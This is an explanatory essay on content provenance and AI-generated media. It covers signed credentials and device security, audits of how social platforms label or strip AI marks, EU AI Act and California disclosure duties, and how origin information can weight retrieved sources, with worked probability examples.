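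A false picture can carry a valid signature if the signer is dishonest or if someone else gains control of the signing process. The signature still passes the mathematical checks, and viewers may trust the picture more than they would have without a credential.

The risk depends on where the signing happens. A cloud service can isolate its keys and its signing software. On an ordinary personal computer, the owner can change or replace any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Phones are in between, because Android and iOS can isolate the signing software and detect some kinds of tampering. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device can't support high confidence, and that cameras and recorders need secure hardware to support it.

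Nikon suspended its credential service in September 2025 after a photographer showed that its Z6 III camera could sign an image it had not captured. The company also revoked the certificates it had issued. Revocation is the right response, but it can cast doubt on authentic photographs from the same cameras.

The C2PA began a conformance programme in 2025 that certifies products and maintains the list of trusted signers. Since version 2.3 of the standard, certificates can also indicate how secure the signing device is. In the invented example, suppose that 5% of authentic photographs have a credential from a secure device and 5% have one from an insecure device, compared with 0.1% and 1% of fakes. The probability that a photograph is authentic would then be 98% with the secure credential and 83% with the insecure one, so using the same "verified" badge for both would be misleading.

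### Do platforms keep and display the records?

Most people see pictures on social media, where a credential cannot inform their judgement if the platform deletes it. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried a Content Credential and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube displayed any notice, and viewers had to open the description to see it.

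One video can't give a reliable rate, but larger audits also found many failures. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms for its first audit, in October 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. In the second audit, in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of Indicator's AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

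Incompatible formats were part of the cause. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta's generator wrote its AI notice into ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put theirs into C2PA manifests. Instagram appeared to read only the photo metadata and LinkedIn only the manifests. Pinterest read both and recognised OpenAI's manifests but not Google's, which used a different version of the standard. The IPTC recommends that generators write the notice in both places.

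In the newest audit, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded the output of ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals, and commonly removed the signals afterwards. The figure in an earlier audit was 33%, but the two audits used different tools and platforms, so the rise is only a rough sign of progress.

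Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts on subjects such as elections and public health, and experts examined 500 of them. The platform had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes they identified. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The lower labelling rate is unsurprising, since people who want to deceive can choose tools that add no signal, or remove the signal before posting.

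A missing label is therefore only weak evidence that a post is genuine. If a platform labels a third of deepfakes and never mislabels genuine posts, the absence of a label lowers the chance that a post is a deepfake only from 50% to 40%.

Platforms can label a larger share of AI-made posts by relying more on detectors, but they will also make more false accusations. On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI-made posts whose creators had not labelled them. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, reports that the company admits its systems will make mistakes and lets creators request a review. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined the policies of 40 platforms between April and June 2025 and found that only Pinterest and Vimeo offered an appeal to people whose own work had been mistakenly labelled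 as AI.

### The European marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act now requires companies that provide generative AI in the EU to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Article 50(4) requires those who use AI to make deepfakes, or some texts on matters of public interest, to disclose visibly that they used AI.

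These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, confirms that this grace period for machine-readable marks has ended. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower of the two is the maximum.

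The accompanying code of practice is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate for showing compliance. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate, and national authorities will assess each case. By 18 November 2026, the Commission listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the section for providers.

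The second draft of the code, from March 2026, recommended combining secure metadata with a watermark (Digital Watch, *EU updates voluntary code for labelling AI-generated content*). The final version dropped some of the first draft's prescriptions and added technical detail, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Companies are also starting to share tools, which could reduce incompatibility between marks. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) names OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA among the companies Google works with on AI transparency.

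Article 50 should increase the share of AI-made files that are marked when they're created. It doesn't raise the share of authentic photographs with a credential, because it doesn't require cameras to sign them. The duty to disclose deepfakes also exempts people who act in a purely personal capacity, as Rijsbosch and colleagues point out, and this could cover many social media users. Article 50 also doesn't require platforms to display the marks. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels as one measure that very large platforms can take against systemic risks, but doesn't require them.

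California's law is more specific, as Young and colleagues described it in January 2026. From January 2027, large platforms must detect and disclose standard provenance data, and keep it where technically feasible. From 2028, manufacturers must offer buyers of new cameras, phones and recorders the option to add such data. If platforms comply, more of this data will reach the people and classifiers that could use it.

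### Documents and retrieved text

Text is harder to mark than pictures. C2PA metadata works only in file formats that can hold it, such as PDF and Office files, and it is lost when someone copies a paragraph out of the file. Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing can defeat text watermarks, which also work poorly on short passages. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has nevertheless set out how it will mark Claude's text. Such a mark can identify text that a model generated, but it doesn't show whether the text is correct.

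For most web pages, a system that retrieves text has only weaker information about origin, such as the address, the publisher's name and the date. It can use this to discard pages from unapproved sources (filtering) or to give better sources more influence (weighting). An invented example shows the difference. Each question has two possible answers and three ordinary web pages, each independently right 70% of the time. For 60% of the questions, there is also a page from a checked archive, which is right 95% of the time.

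| Use of origin | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and count every page equally | 83.1% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Filter, and answer only from the archive | 57.0% | 3.0% | 40.0% |
| Weight each page by its source's reliability | 88.4% | 11.6% | 0% |

Weighting works best here if the system has to answer every question. The archive's report has odds of 19 to 1, while three ordinary pages that agree with each other have combined odds of about 13 to 1, so the system follows the archive even when all three pages contradict it. Filtering makes sense if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. But it can exclude the only witness to a new event, such as a passer-by with a phone, who isn't on the list of approved sources.

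The experiments in "How should conflicting evidence be combined?" suggest that weighting sources by their record improves results and that discounting copies can help even more. None of the experiments used retrieved text, so the gains on such text could be larger or smaller.

Adding a source's record to a language model's prompt may not have the same effect, since some models can identify the better record but don't use it. A developer who knows how reliable the sources are would do better to weight them outside the model, or at least to test whether the model uses their records.

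### A firm footing for some questions

The best argument for provenance is that it connects a report to a source whose record someone can check. Suppose a news agency is right 95% of the time, and 90% of the pages that carry its name are really its own. If the impostors are right half the time, a report under the agency's name is right 90.5% of the time. Verifying the signature raises this to about 95%. If half of the pages are impostors, verification raises accuracy from 72.5% to about 95%. A valid signature from an unknown source adds little, because there is no record of how often that source has been right.

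Provenance can also show that several reports share a source, which no combination rule can determine from the reports alone. If three news sites show a photograph of an open bridge and all three copies have the same manifest, the sites used one photograph, and a classifier should count it once. The time of capture can also show that the photograph is from last year. Both uses work even if most cameras don't sign their pictures, as long as the one that took this photograph did and its credential survives publication.

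Patchy adoption therefore limits how many cases provenance can settle, but it is no reason to ignore a credential that is present. It becomes a more serious objection when classifiers draw conclusions from a missing credential. Suppose credentials reach the 95% adoption in the earlier table, but in one region only 20% of authentic photographs have them because people there use old phones. If the odds were even beforehand, an unsigned photograph from that region has a 44% chance of being authentic. A classifier that used the worldwide figure would put the chance at 4.8% and dismiss honest witnesses. Young and colleagues raise the same concern about people who record human rights abuses without access to formal provenance tools.

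A classifier could avoid this error by estimating adoption separately for each region, device and platform. Where nobody has those figures, it should ignore a missing credential and judge the picture on other evidence. This gives up a useful clue against forgers, who can leave the credential out, but it avoids penalising people whose phones don't add one.

Misplaced trust is harder to correct, because it grows as the system improves. Young and colleagues make this point about detectors, whose errors do the most damage when people trust them most, and it applies equally to signatures. If 98% of credentialed pictures are real, about one in 50 is fake, and a newsroom that stops checking signed pictures will publish it. The classifier therefore needs to know more than whether a credential is valid. It also needs the signer's identity and record, the security of the device and the list of edits,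 and it should weigh these against all its other evidence about the event.
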